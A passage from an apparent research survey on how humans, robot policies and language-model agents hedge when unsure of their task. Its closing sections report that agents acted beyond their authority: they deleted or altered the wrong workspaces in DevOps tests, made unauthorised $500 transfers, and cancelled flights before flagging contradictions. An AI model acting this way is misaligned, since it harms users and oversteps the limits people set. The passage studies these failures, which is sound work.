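| First | 0.40–0.50 | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |
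| Second | 0.28–0.30 | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| Second | 0.36–0.38 | 27% | 40% | 31% |

In all four rows, people chose the more successful kind of reach more often. In the first experiment, direct reaches succeeded a little less than half the time, as expected if people guessed a target and usually couldn't switch, so a direct reach was close to a full commitment.

People didn't make the best choice every time. If the success rate for each kind of reach had stayed the same, taking the middle path on every slow reach in the first experiment would have raised overall success from about 68% to 74.5%. At the higher speed, always reaching directly would have raised it from about 43% to 44.7%. Three of the sixteen participants never took a middle path.

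Participants partly chose the speeds in the table, so something else about a slow reach could have influenced their choice of path. But instructing people to move slowly or quickly had the same effect. In the second experiment, they took a middle path on 21% of reaches in the slow blocks and 3% in the fast ones.

### One plan or a blend of two?

A middle path might be a useful side effect of preparing for both targets rather than a hedge. Many researchers have argued that the brain prepares a movement to each possible target and then averages the two plans. This account doesn't predict that people will stop averaging when they move faster, so the results from Wong and Haith count against it as a general rule.

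Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, accept that averaging isn't automatic but raise a problem with the speed test. Success at high speed requires a direct reach, so people may deliberately pick a target before they move. That would explain why middle paths disappear at high speed, but not what produces them at low speed.

In the first experiment, sixteen people held a robotic handle that pushed the hand sideways as they reached. It pushed one way on reaches to the left or right target and the opposite way on reaches to a central target. With practice, people learned to push back against each force. They then faced trials in which both the left and right targets appeared, and one vanished after the hand had moved 3 centimetres.

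Both side targets required the same sideways push, so an average of the two plans would have included that push. A plan made for the middle path would have included the opposite push, which people had learned for the central target. The forces that Alhussein and Smith measured were significantly closer to those expected from a plan for the middle path.

In a second experiment, an obstacle blocked the direct path to one target. Under the averaging account, people would carry over part of their usual detour, even where this took them closer to the obstacle. With a single plan aimed at success, they would keep a safe distance from it. Alhussein and Smith report that the results again favoured the single plan.

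The force result rules out a simple average of two sets of muscle commands, but not every kind of averaging. *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition*, also from 2021, describes a theory in which the brain averages the target locations and plans one movement to the point between them. That movement would also require the central push. But averaging locations doesn't explain why people choose the middle path mostly at speeds where it helps, so the speed and force experiments are more convincing together than either is alone.

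In 2023, *Deciding While Acting* reported results compatible with both accounts, from an experiment not designed to separate them. Wong, Green and Isaacs (2022), in *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success*, found that when the two targets differed in reward and chance of success, direct reaches favoured one target and middle paths favoured the other. They conclude that these are separate strategies and that people weigh reward against the chance of success differently in each.

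### What carries over to networks?

The reaching experiments show that a learner can hedge when it helps and mostly stop when it doesn't, even if the odds of the two tasks never change. Researchers could run the same test on a network by varying how much time remains after the cue arrives.

But we can't predict from these results whether a particular network would pass. People have a lifetime of practice at moving before they know exactly where to go, while a network may have only its training episodes. Participants may also have been trying to save effort or avoid risk, whereas a network is trained to optimise a single number. If Wong and colleagues are right that people value the same targets differently depending on their strategy, people aren't simply maximising average reward.

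A middle path may also be easier to discover than waiting in the corridor. A person can aim slightly to one side and find that a late correction is easier. The robot either waits or doesn't, and waiting doesn't help it until it has learned to follow the message.

Wong and Haith suggest that some of the people who never took a middle path may not have discovered it. The same could be true of a network that never waits. Its designers could test this by forcing it to wait in some training episodes. Once it follows messages reliably, they could give it a choice and see whether it keeps waiting.

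## Do policies use the task information they are given?

A cue can remove the reason to hedge only if the policy acts on it. Suppose the owner clearly says "glasses" before the household robot leaves the kitchen, but the robot's network never learned to respond to the owner's voice. The robot then picks the same door whatever the owner says. It is effectively a blind policy, or an adaptive one if it can still find out the task some other way.

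This can be true even if the network doesn't represent any doubt, because training fits its behaviour to the observations it does use. So to predict whether such a policy will hedge, we need to know what it relies on instead of the cue.

### Goals that enter early or late

The usual design for goal inputs goes back to universal value function approximators, which Schaul and colleagues proposed in 2015. One network takes the state and a representation of the goal as input and estimates how much reward each action will lead to on that goal. Because the goal enters at the first layer, all of the network's computation can be specific to that goal.

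Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, tested a network called LEO that takes only the state as input. It outputs a table with a row for every goal and a column for every action. The policy then uses the commanded goal only to select the row from which it picks its action.

The advantage of this is in training. A trip to the garage for the drill can also teach a robot how to reach the stepladder. After action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, LEO updates the row of every goal g at once by reducing the error

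$$\left(R_g(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_g(s',a')-Q_g(s,a)\right)^2,$$

where Q_g(s,a) is the table's entry for goal g and action a. With 512 goals, LEO ran 34% slower than a network that learned about one goal at a time, but 264 times faster than one that repeated the update separately for each goal.

Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on Craftax, a survival game with goals that range from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final boss. LEO had a clearly higher average success rate than the standard designs on the full game's 512 goals. But in a simpler version with 136 goals, it did worse than a standard network that also learned from goals it had reached by accident. Even in the full game, LEO did well on many hard goals but often fell behind on easy ones.

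They suggest that LEO spreads its capacity over hundreds of goals when only one matters, because it has to build a single representation that suits them all. This is a conjecture, but their remedy is consistent with it. They trained a LEO network and a standard network on the same experience and used LEO to guide the standard one. In one example, LEO learned early to collect coal, though not very well. The standard network learned from these successes and became good at the task, which it never did when trained alone. The combination did well on both hard and easy goals.

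Using the goal late makes LEO less accurate, but it gives the policy no reason to hedge. The formula takes the maximum separately for each goal, so the values in the row for wood depend only on how much a state helps to get wood. Although the goals share a representation of the world, the policy acts for one goal at a time. The average of the rows' maxima would estimate how useful a state is across tasks, as in the delayed game, but LEO never uses that average to choose an action. Also, although the goal enters the computation late, it still arrives before the action, unlike the owner's call in the kitchen.

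### Training without task labels

A policy can also infer the task from context, without a label. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) trained policies on mixtures of tasks without using task labels in any part of training. At each step, their network combines the latest observation with the previous action and reward. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then processes the sequence so far, and the policy uses the result to choose its action.

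Designers often use task labels to adjust training as well as to tell the policy its task. If one game gives thousands of points and another gives one, errors on the first can dominate training, so a designer who knows which game is which can rescale each game's errors. Grigsby and colleagues instead had the network predict which of a fixed set of ranges the future reward would fall into, which makes reward size matter much less. They made a similar change to how the policy learns. On 45 robot manipulation tasks, their policies had more than double the success rate of an earlier memory-based method after 100 million training steps each.

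Withholding the task label doesn't necessarily hide the task. Grigsby and colleagues point out that a policy might distinguish a pick-and-place task from a door-opening task from a single observation of the objects on the table. The exact goal within each task remains hidden, and the policy has to infer it from reward.

Their experiments also limit how much a policy loses while working out which task it has. In a set of 27 memory games, a policy might lose valuable time identifying the game, so it got a first trial that didn't count toward its score. In the manipulation tasks, the score was the total over three episodes, and a reset after each one undid any commitment the policy had made. So these experiments don't test whether a policy keeps its options open while it identifies its task.

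### Robots that follow the scene

Recognising the task from the objects on the table works as long as those objects always go with the same task, but it fails when someone asks for a different one. Recent tests of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, show that this failure is common.

In these models, a pretrained vision-language network processes the image and the instruction together, and another part of the model uses the result to generate movement. The image usually supplies hundreds or thousands of tokens, the small units of network input, while the instruction supplies a few dozen. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this imbalance may weaken the instruction's influence.

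One study removed the instruction from three policies trained on LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a network without any instructions. The table gives success rates in percent. The second column shows the average over all four suites with instructions, and the last four columns show results without them.

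| Policy | With instructions | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| Trained without instructions | 96.5 | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene goes with one task, so a policy can often succeed without being told what to do. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share the same scene. A policy that isn't told the task and can finish only one per episode can succeed at most 10% of the time there, for example by always doing the same task. Three of the four results are close to 10%, but the scores alone don't show that the policies always did the same task.

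The effect of removing the instruction varies between studies and models. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that π0.5 succeeded on only 31.6% of Object episodes without an instruction, and a smaller model, SmolVLA, on none of 500. SmolVLA also failed all 12 trials with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the correct prompt. However, a version of SmolVLA trained for a different benchmark, MetaWorld, did almost as well on that benchmark's easy tasks without an instruction (82%) as with one (85%).

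A policy may fail without an instruction simply because it never saw an empty one in training, so removing the instruction can make a policy look more attentive to language than it is. Asking for a different object in the same scene is more informative. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with four policies in LIBERO's Object suite and two on real robots. The new object was always visible and within reach, and in the simulated tests it had appeared in the training set. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the policy made a committed attempt at each object, and the percentage in which it completed the task with that object.

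| Setting | Policy | New object: attempted | New object: completed | Usual object: attempted | Usual object: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
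| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict how the scene will change, but this didn't make them better at following the new instruction. Earlier tests had similar results. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success rates were close to zero when the target changed, and that policies still tended to go for the original object. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters, and it grasped at empty air when the object was gone.

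Fang and colleagues assigned new tasks in familiar scenes, some of them with unfamiliar objects. On average, π0.5 completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the usual one 60.9% of the time. Lack of skill explains part of this, but probably not all. When Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from the scene in one set of tasks, the average success rate of three policies on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

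### Does the instruction get through at all?

These policies do respond to language in some ways. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the Object suite and from 98% to 11.7% in the Goal suite. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react strongly to empty task descriptions and especially to words about direction, but comparatively little to abstract rewording or the names of absent objects.

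A network may even contain the correct task information without using it to choose actions. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that identified the newly requested object almost perfectly, but the robots still reached for the old one. So these policies mostly didn't "know" their task in the sense used here, which requires their actions to depend on it.

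When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 "do not" followed by a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. This is compatible with the instruction serving as little more than a name for a familiar routine. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that instructions about how to carry out a task generally failed to improve success, which suggests that language may serve mainly to identify the task. A name is enough to remove uncertainty about the task, but only if the policy uses it to choose between tasks.

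### Why training can leave the instruction unused

Suppose that during training, whenever there was a half-built shelf on the kitchen table, the owner asked for the drill, and whenever there was an open newspaper, they asked for the glasses. A robot that looks at the table does as well as one that listens to the owner. Let q be the chance that the best guess from the scene is right. If the correct task earns 1 and any other earns 0, following the instruction instead of the scene adds

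$$1-q.$$

If the scene always predicts the task, the benefit of using the instruction is zero, and training does not favour a network that uses it. If the scene predicts the task 98% of the time, the benefit is 0.02, and the instruction contradicts the scene's prediction in only one training episode in fifty. In LIBERO's Goal suite, a guess from the scene is right a tenth of the time, so the benefit is 0.9. This fits the results, since policies there do very well with an instruction and very badly without one.

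Most of these robot policies learn by copying demonstrations rather than from reward, but the reasoning is much the same. The instruction is useful in training only if it helps the network predict the demonstrated action. Lian and colleagues express the limit as

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

The left side is how much information the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the image v is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known. If two instructions are equally likely in a given scene, the limit is 1 bit. If one of them is used 95% of the time, the limit is 0.29 bits, and if the scene always comes with the same instruction, the limit is zero.

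In practice, the scene rarely reveals everything about the task. Lian and colleagues also trained networks on large, varied collections of real robot data. The training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, which they call comparable. But in a simulated test outside the training data, the network trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while one of the same basic design that received instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time. So the instructions probably mattered more in that data than the small difference in training error suggests.

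The formulas also don't explain why a policy would rely on the scene instead of the instruction. When both predict the task perfectly, a network that relied only on the instruction would do just as well in training. Policies probably favor the scene partly because they have to process the image anyway to find the object, and the large number of image tokens may also contribute. Jiang and colleagues found that before they trained π0.5 on the robot tasks, its internal representations of instructions were grouped mainly by the requested object. Afterward, the middle layers grouped them mainly by scene. They don't claim that this change caused the failures.

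If the scene predicts the task too well, designers can collect several tasks for each scene. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) built a benchmark of this kind and added matching training data. Success rose from 0% to 90% when they trained on a single task, but only from 0% to 28% when they trained on many. A network may therefore not learn to use an instruction even when it is useful.

Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the instruction's influence without retraining the original policy. At each step, they compared the policy's action with that of a network that received only the image, then exaggerated the difference. This raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. They also tried training a single policy with the instruction missing in some episodes, so that it could predict actions with and without one. In one set of tasks, even with the difference exaggerated, this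 policy completed the new task only 3.7% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the original policy on its own. It did the usual task 86.5% of the time. Practice at acting without an instruction seems to have taught the policy to do the usual task rather than to keep several tasks achievable.

### Ignoring a cue is different from hedging

The policies that Jiang and colleagues tested usually committed fully to the wrong task, like a robot that ignores a request for the glasses and goes out of the back door for the drill. For every policy, the robot made a committed attempt at the usual object in at least 80% of trials.

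Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 a new instruction and mapped where it grasped over 50 trials. The grasps were spread around both the requested object and the usual one. This spread is across trials, so it doesn't show hedging. A hedging robot would move its hand within a single trial to a position from which it could still reach either object, as people did when they took a middle path between two targets.

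These tests also gave the policies no reason to hedge, even if they were unsure of their task, because the full instruction came at the start and no further information followed. The tests show that ignoring an instruction can lead to early commitment, but not what the same policies would do if they could expect a clearer cue later.

The corridor example shows when ignoring a cue would lead to hedging. Suppose the parcel has a legible label, but the delivery robot's network doesn't use it. The robot does use messages, which still arrive 80% of the time if it waits, though waiting reduces its reward by 0.1. If nothing else in the corridor indicates the right office, the robot should wait, just as it should with no label. It then earns 0.8, while a robot that read the label would earn 1.

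Suppose that in training, 95% of parcels on red trolleys went to the north office. For a robot that relies on the trolley, waiting would lower its average reward by 0.06 (0.8 × 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.06), so it learns not to wait. If the building later uses red trolleys equally for both offices, the robot will still go north without waiting and will be wrong half the time, even though every parcel has the correct address on it.

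## Do ambiguous instructions make language-model agents hedge?

Suppose a user tells a language-model agent to "delete the failed workspace" on a company's build server, where three workspaces have failed. The agent can use tools to run commands and change files without a person approving each step. The user wants one workspace gone, but an engineer still needs the logs in the other two. Unlike the robot policies in the previous section, which often ignored a clear instruction, this agent can follow its instruction literally and still delete the wrong workspace.

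*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together don't determine which actions the user wants. It distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. "Delete the failed workspace" is clear if only one workspace has failed but underspecified if two have. A word with two meanings doesn't make a request underspecified if the context rules one of them out.

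For the agent, such an instruction is a task cue with q below 1. If the agent has no other information, its chance of picking the right workspace is 1/3. If it finds that the user created one of the three and a colleague created the others, q may be closer to 0.9.

### Five ways to hedge

An agent in this position can hedge in several ways:

- It can ask which workspace the user means.
- It can look for more information, for example in the build log or in earlier messages.
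- It can do the reversible steps first, such as archiving a workspace before it deletes anything.
- It can cover several readings. An agent that writes reports can answer two versions of a question in one report.
- It can defer, which here means listing the three workspaces and leaving them alone until the user decides.

Which of these works depends on the task. Looking for more information helps only if the agent can find the answer, and a build log may not show what the user meant. Covering several readings suits answers better than actions, since deleting all three workspaces would cover every reading but also destroy the logs. Covering several readings is a compromise, like leaving the parcel at reception, and doesn't require the agent to learn its task later.

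An agent may also state an assumption and carry on. An agent that says the user probably meant the oldest workspace and then deletes that workspace has committed as fully as one that says nothing. If the task is to write a report, stating the assumption may at least help the user notice the mistake and ask again.

### When should an agent stop guessing?

Under the gain formula from the corridor example, an agent should hedge more as its doubt grows and as a wrong action does more damage, and less as the downside of asking grows. The formula multiplies doubt by damage, so an agent has no reason to ask about a dangerous command that can mean only one thing.

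An agent can usually also leave things as they are, as the robot could by keeping its parcel. A guess that is right with probability q is then worse than doing nothing if a wrong action does more than q/(1−q) times as much harm as the right one does good. With three equally likely workspaces, the agent should not guess if a wrong deletion does more than half as much harm as the right one does good. This is true even if nobody would answer a question, as in several of the experiments, where asking one ended the run.

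### Does more doubt lead to more hedging?

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on routine DevOps tasks (releasing and running software), such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. Within a family, only the instruction changed, while the files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same.

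The versions of each task differed in how precisely the instruction identified the target, how clearly it stated the intended action, and which kind of system the action affected. Precision and clarity each had four levels, and the least precise instructions left several possible targets ("the old one"). The system was either contained or a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect other people. This gave 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. Automatic checks compared the system before and after each run to find what the agent had changed.

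Ji and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls and return the results. The agents could act without confirmation. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent acted, for the clearest and least clear levels of target and of intent, and for both levels of possible damage. The last column shows the percentage of all of each agent's runs that ended with a question to the user.

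| Model and harness | Target: clear / unclear | Intent: clear / vague | Possible damage: small / large | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 63.7 / 38.6 | 58.0 / 41.3 | 49.3 / 46.1 | 38.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 65.3 / 36.4 | 60.3 / 42.3 | 50.0 / 46.8 | 44.5 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 64.7 / 51.7 | 62.8 / 44.6 | 60.0 / 55.0 | 10.5 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 51.7 / 43.7 | 61.9 / 35.9 | 47.4 / 48.8 | 31.8 |
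| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 82.9 / 81.3 | 87.0 / 81.5 | 83.1 / 83.0 | 1.7 |

As the formula predicts, four of the five agents acted clearly less often when the target was unclear, and questions became steadily more common as the target became harder to identify. The exception, DeepSeek-v4, acted in more than 80% of runs whether or not it could identify the target.

Vague intent had a less regular effect on how often agents asked questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30% of runs at the clearest level, 63% at the second vaguest and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent with an unclear target can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, while an agent with a very vague intent has nothing specific to ask about. In the formula, a vague question has a lower p because the answer is less likely to settle the matter.

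When agents did act, an unclear target usually led them to the wrong object. Among runs in which an agent acted, the share that touched a wrong target rose from 9.6% with the clearest instructions to 75.1% with the least clear ones. A guess was therefore right at most a quarter of the time, so guessing was a bad bet if a mistake did more than a third as much harm as success did good. Deleting the wrong production data surely does more than that. Across the whole benchmark, agents touched a wrong object or went beyond the necessary scope in 27% to 46% of runs, depending on the model and harness. (As a share of the runs in which they acted at all, the figure is 56% to 68%.)

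An agent could lower its error rate by asking about everything, so it also matters whether it proceeds when the instruction is complete. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair, and the other task has a single change that gives it a reason to refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

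The 17 models scored between 34% and 69% on pairs where the change removed a necessary detail, and between 19% and 53% on pairs where it made the requested action ambiguous. Most of these models can therefore sometimes tell a complete instruction from an incomplete one, but even the best failed on nearly a third of the pairs with a missing detail.

### Research agents that fill in the gaps

Coding agents can list the candidate workspaces, but an agent that writes research reports may have nothing to list, because only the user knows the missing detail. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three agents that search the web and write long answers with sources. To find out what people leave out, they first collected 203 questions that three junior researchers had to rewrite after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information,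 most often the scope of the question (such as a period, place or population), a technical term or a preference about the answer.

They then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three existing benchmarks, one kind at a time or all together, without telling the agents that anything was missing. They sorted 1,922 responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and continued, or gave no sign of noticing a gap. The ranges in the table cover the three benchmarks.

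| Agent | Asked, one kind of detail missing | Asked, all kinds missing | Stated an assumption, all missing | No sign of noticing, all missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–0.4% | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0–9.5% | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0–4.4% | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Greater uncertainty about the task made GPT-5.4 ask for clarification more often, as predicted, but always in fewer than 20% of runs. It hardly affected the other two agents. The missing details mattered, because removing them all lowered scores against the original question by 26% to 65%. Citations supported the answers about as well as before, so the agents mostly wrote well-supported answers to a different question.

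A missing detail is worth asking about only when the possible readings call for different answers, just as the delivery robot had no reason to wait if either office would do. One benchmark item asked how methotrexate treats moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, a skin disease. DR Tulu still got full marks when the severity was removed, because the answer was much the same for both readings. In another example, removing the words about bleeding after a tonsillectomy moved the answer towards bleeding in the lungs and halved its score.

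When Wen and colleagues removed all the details, the agents moved between aspects of the topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They seemed to be looking for more information, but no web page can show which patients the user had in mind, and the agents' later searches made no greater use of what they had already found. In one example, covering several readings lowered the score. After "a fungus" replaced the name of a species, DR Tulu wrote about two kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

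Stating an assumption didn't prevent the loss of quality either. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing a gap. The assumptions may not have caused the extra loss, since agents may be more likely to notice a gap when it is serious. Wen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

### Does greater possible damage make agents more careful?

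In the DevOps tests, agents acted almost as often when the damage from a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Haiku in Claude Code asked slightly more often when the damage would spread, in 47.1% of runs rather than 42.0%, and outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of all runs.

Ji and colleagues reasonably explain that danger alone doesn't prompt an agent to ask a question because it doesn't point to a missing fact. But an agent that already doubts which workspace to delete has something to ask, and it should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. Fifteen of the 16 combinations of target and intent leave something open, so an effect of this kind should have shown up in the overall rates.

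The test compares only two levels of possible damage, and it changes only the wording, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files and services in both cases. The vaguer statements of intent also included hints that the system was in production. Some of the caution shown in the table as a reaction to vague intent may therefore have been a reaction to danger.

Liu and colleagues also test this prediction. About half of their task pairs involve an action that changes something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest involve only requests for information. Agents that took possible damage into account should hold back more reliably on tasks that change something. The agents correctly held back on 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of the informational ones, and seven of the 17 models declined less often when an action would change something.

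This comparison is between different tasks, and in many of them the reason to hold back was something other than ambiguity, such as a broken tool. But it shares few weaknesses with the DevOps test, and neither showed the predicted effect.

### What does a question gain, and what does it cost?

The experiments so far measure whether agents ask, but not how much an answer would help them. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this on long tasks such as repairing software or preparing a payroll file. They took complete instructions from three existing benchmarks, removed one or two pieces of information and kept 285 of the resulting versions. Another language model, which could see the original instruction, played the user and supplied the missing details if the agent asked.

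The table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the models that Pu and colleagues tested on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Complete instruction | Information removed | Information removed, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

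On MCP-Atlas, asking questions let agents recover more than half of the performance they had lost to missing information. Most of the gain came from cases where earlier trials without the information had always failed. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 14% of the time without questions and 70% with them. In cases where agents could reliably infer the missing detail, it succeeded 90% of the time without questions. Asking therefore helped more when the agent was more uncertain, which is consistent with the formula.

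The agents differed much more in how often they asked questions than in how much the answers helped. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and did not improve, though it started higher, at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All the agents had the same tasks and the same user, and were told in advance that the task might be missing critical information, so these rates don't show how often they would detect a gap without that warning.

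Pu and colleagues also varied how much a question would interrupt the user, testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas. They described the user as a supervisor waiting to answer, as someone doing other work but available, or as a busy executive. The last column gives the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passed. Without questions, this share was 39.3%.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 trials | Checkpoints passed |
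|---|---|---|
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 64.9% |
| Available user | 241 | 63.1% |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |

The agent asked fewer questions when asking seemed more burdensome, as the theory predicts, and it seems to have dropped the less useful ones. On average, each question to the executive added about 40% of a completed task, and each of the 142 additional questions to the supervisor added about 19%. If a task's value is proportional to the checkpoints passed, those additional questions were worth asking only if the burden of each on the user was less than a fifth of the value of a finished task.

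But the descriptions also told the agents what to do, besides stating the downside of asking. The agent with the supervisor read "Do not guess", and the one with the executive was told to interrupt only if it would otherwise get the facts wrong. An agent that just followed these instructions would have produced the same pattern without weighing anything. A better test would state only the downside, for example that each question delays the work by ten minutes, and leave the decision to the agent.

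Asking also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns its task. Pu and colleagues had a language model review the trials that included questions. It found that the agent had asked about the wrong thing in 41% of these trials, and in 58% of the ones that failed. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compares several strategies for dealing with ambiguity on question-answering benchmarks with a simulated user. On two benchmarks, asking for clarification made conversations about twice as long and lowered accuracy, from 63.5% to 59.8% on one and from 66.2% to 61.7% on the other. It led to fewer wrong assumptions but also to many repeated and irrelevant questions. An agent that asks poor questions has a low p and may be right to ask less often.

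### Three reasons an agent might guess

An agent that deletes one of three failed workspaces without asking may not have noticed that there was more than one. It may have noticed but judged that asking wasn't worthwhile, or expected that nobody would answer. Or it may have learned a habit of proceeding even when it has noticed the ambiguity and could easily ask. These causes produce the same behaviour but need different remedies.

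*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Nine of the models identified more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but none of the ten asked for clarification on more than 5% of them when simply answering.

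This suggests that the models noticed the ambiguity and answered anyway, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 70% and 68%, so it could hardly tell the two kinds apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better, with 55% and 30%. Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous may itself prompt the answer "yes". These are also older models, and a wrong answer to a trivia question does the user very little harm.

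The wording of an instruction can affect whether an agent notices that a detail is missing. Pu and colleagues compared instructions that left a detail out with ones that replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Gemini 3 Flash lacked the same information in both cases, but it succeeded 29.6% of the time when the detail was left out and 19.2% when a vague phrase replaced it. They report that vague phrases often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions. An agent that kept track of what it needed to know should have been less easily misled by an instruction that only looked complete.

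Agents also went ahead after receiving information that should have stopped them. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, some reasons to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, a tool had already returned the relevant information. That information may have had no effect on the agent's decision, as with the robots that reached for the wrong object even though their networks represented the requested one. But in some runs the agent mentioned the problem before going ahead. For example, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that they had no tool to verify $500 transfers, then made the transfers without authorisation.

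In another of these tasks, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before flagging the contradiction. They could have hedged by checking the new booking first, without disturbing anyone, so it is hard to blame their failure to hedge on the burden of asking the user. Either they did not detect the contradiction in time or they tended to carry out instructions in the order given.

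The harness also matters. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of DevOps runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. If so, the model often detected the gap in both harnesses but was more likely to ask when asking was easy. The tool could have this effect by reducing the effort of asking or by interrupting a habit.

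Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time and observing how the agent responds. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an agent that has been guessing.

| Change to the test | Agent didn't notice the gap | Agent judged asking too costly | Agent has a habit of proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it separately if the instruction is ambiguous | Can't tell ambiguous from clear | Can tell | Can tell |
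| Point out that a detail is missing | Asks more | Little change | Little change |
| Make questions cheaper or answers more certain | Little change | Asks more | Little change |
| Raise the damage from a mistake | Little change | Asks more or defers | Little change |
| Offer a reversible action that is just as quick | No special use when in doubt | Uses it when in doubt | Often ignores it |

The last row is especially useful because the agent can hedge without asking the user anything. Suppose an agent told to delete a failed workspace can either delete it permanently or archive it for a week, and both take one command. When three workspaces have failed, an agent that knows it is unsure which one to remove but doesn't want to disturb the user should choose the archive. It has no such reason when only one has failed. If it deletes permanently in both cases, reluctance to disturb the user can't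 be the explanation.

None of these studies makes all five changes with the same agent, so the existing evidence rules out little. The weak response to possible damage counts against the idea that agents notice their doubt and weigh it against the drawbacks of asking, at least in the DevOps tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to the busy executive is some evidence for it. Su and Cardie suspect that the cause is a habit, because training rewards models for answers that people find helpful, but they didn't test the effect of training. If they are right, training is the more likely remedy, for example with a method like the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), where the agent asks only if it expects the answer to reduce its doubt about the user's goal.

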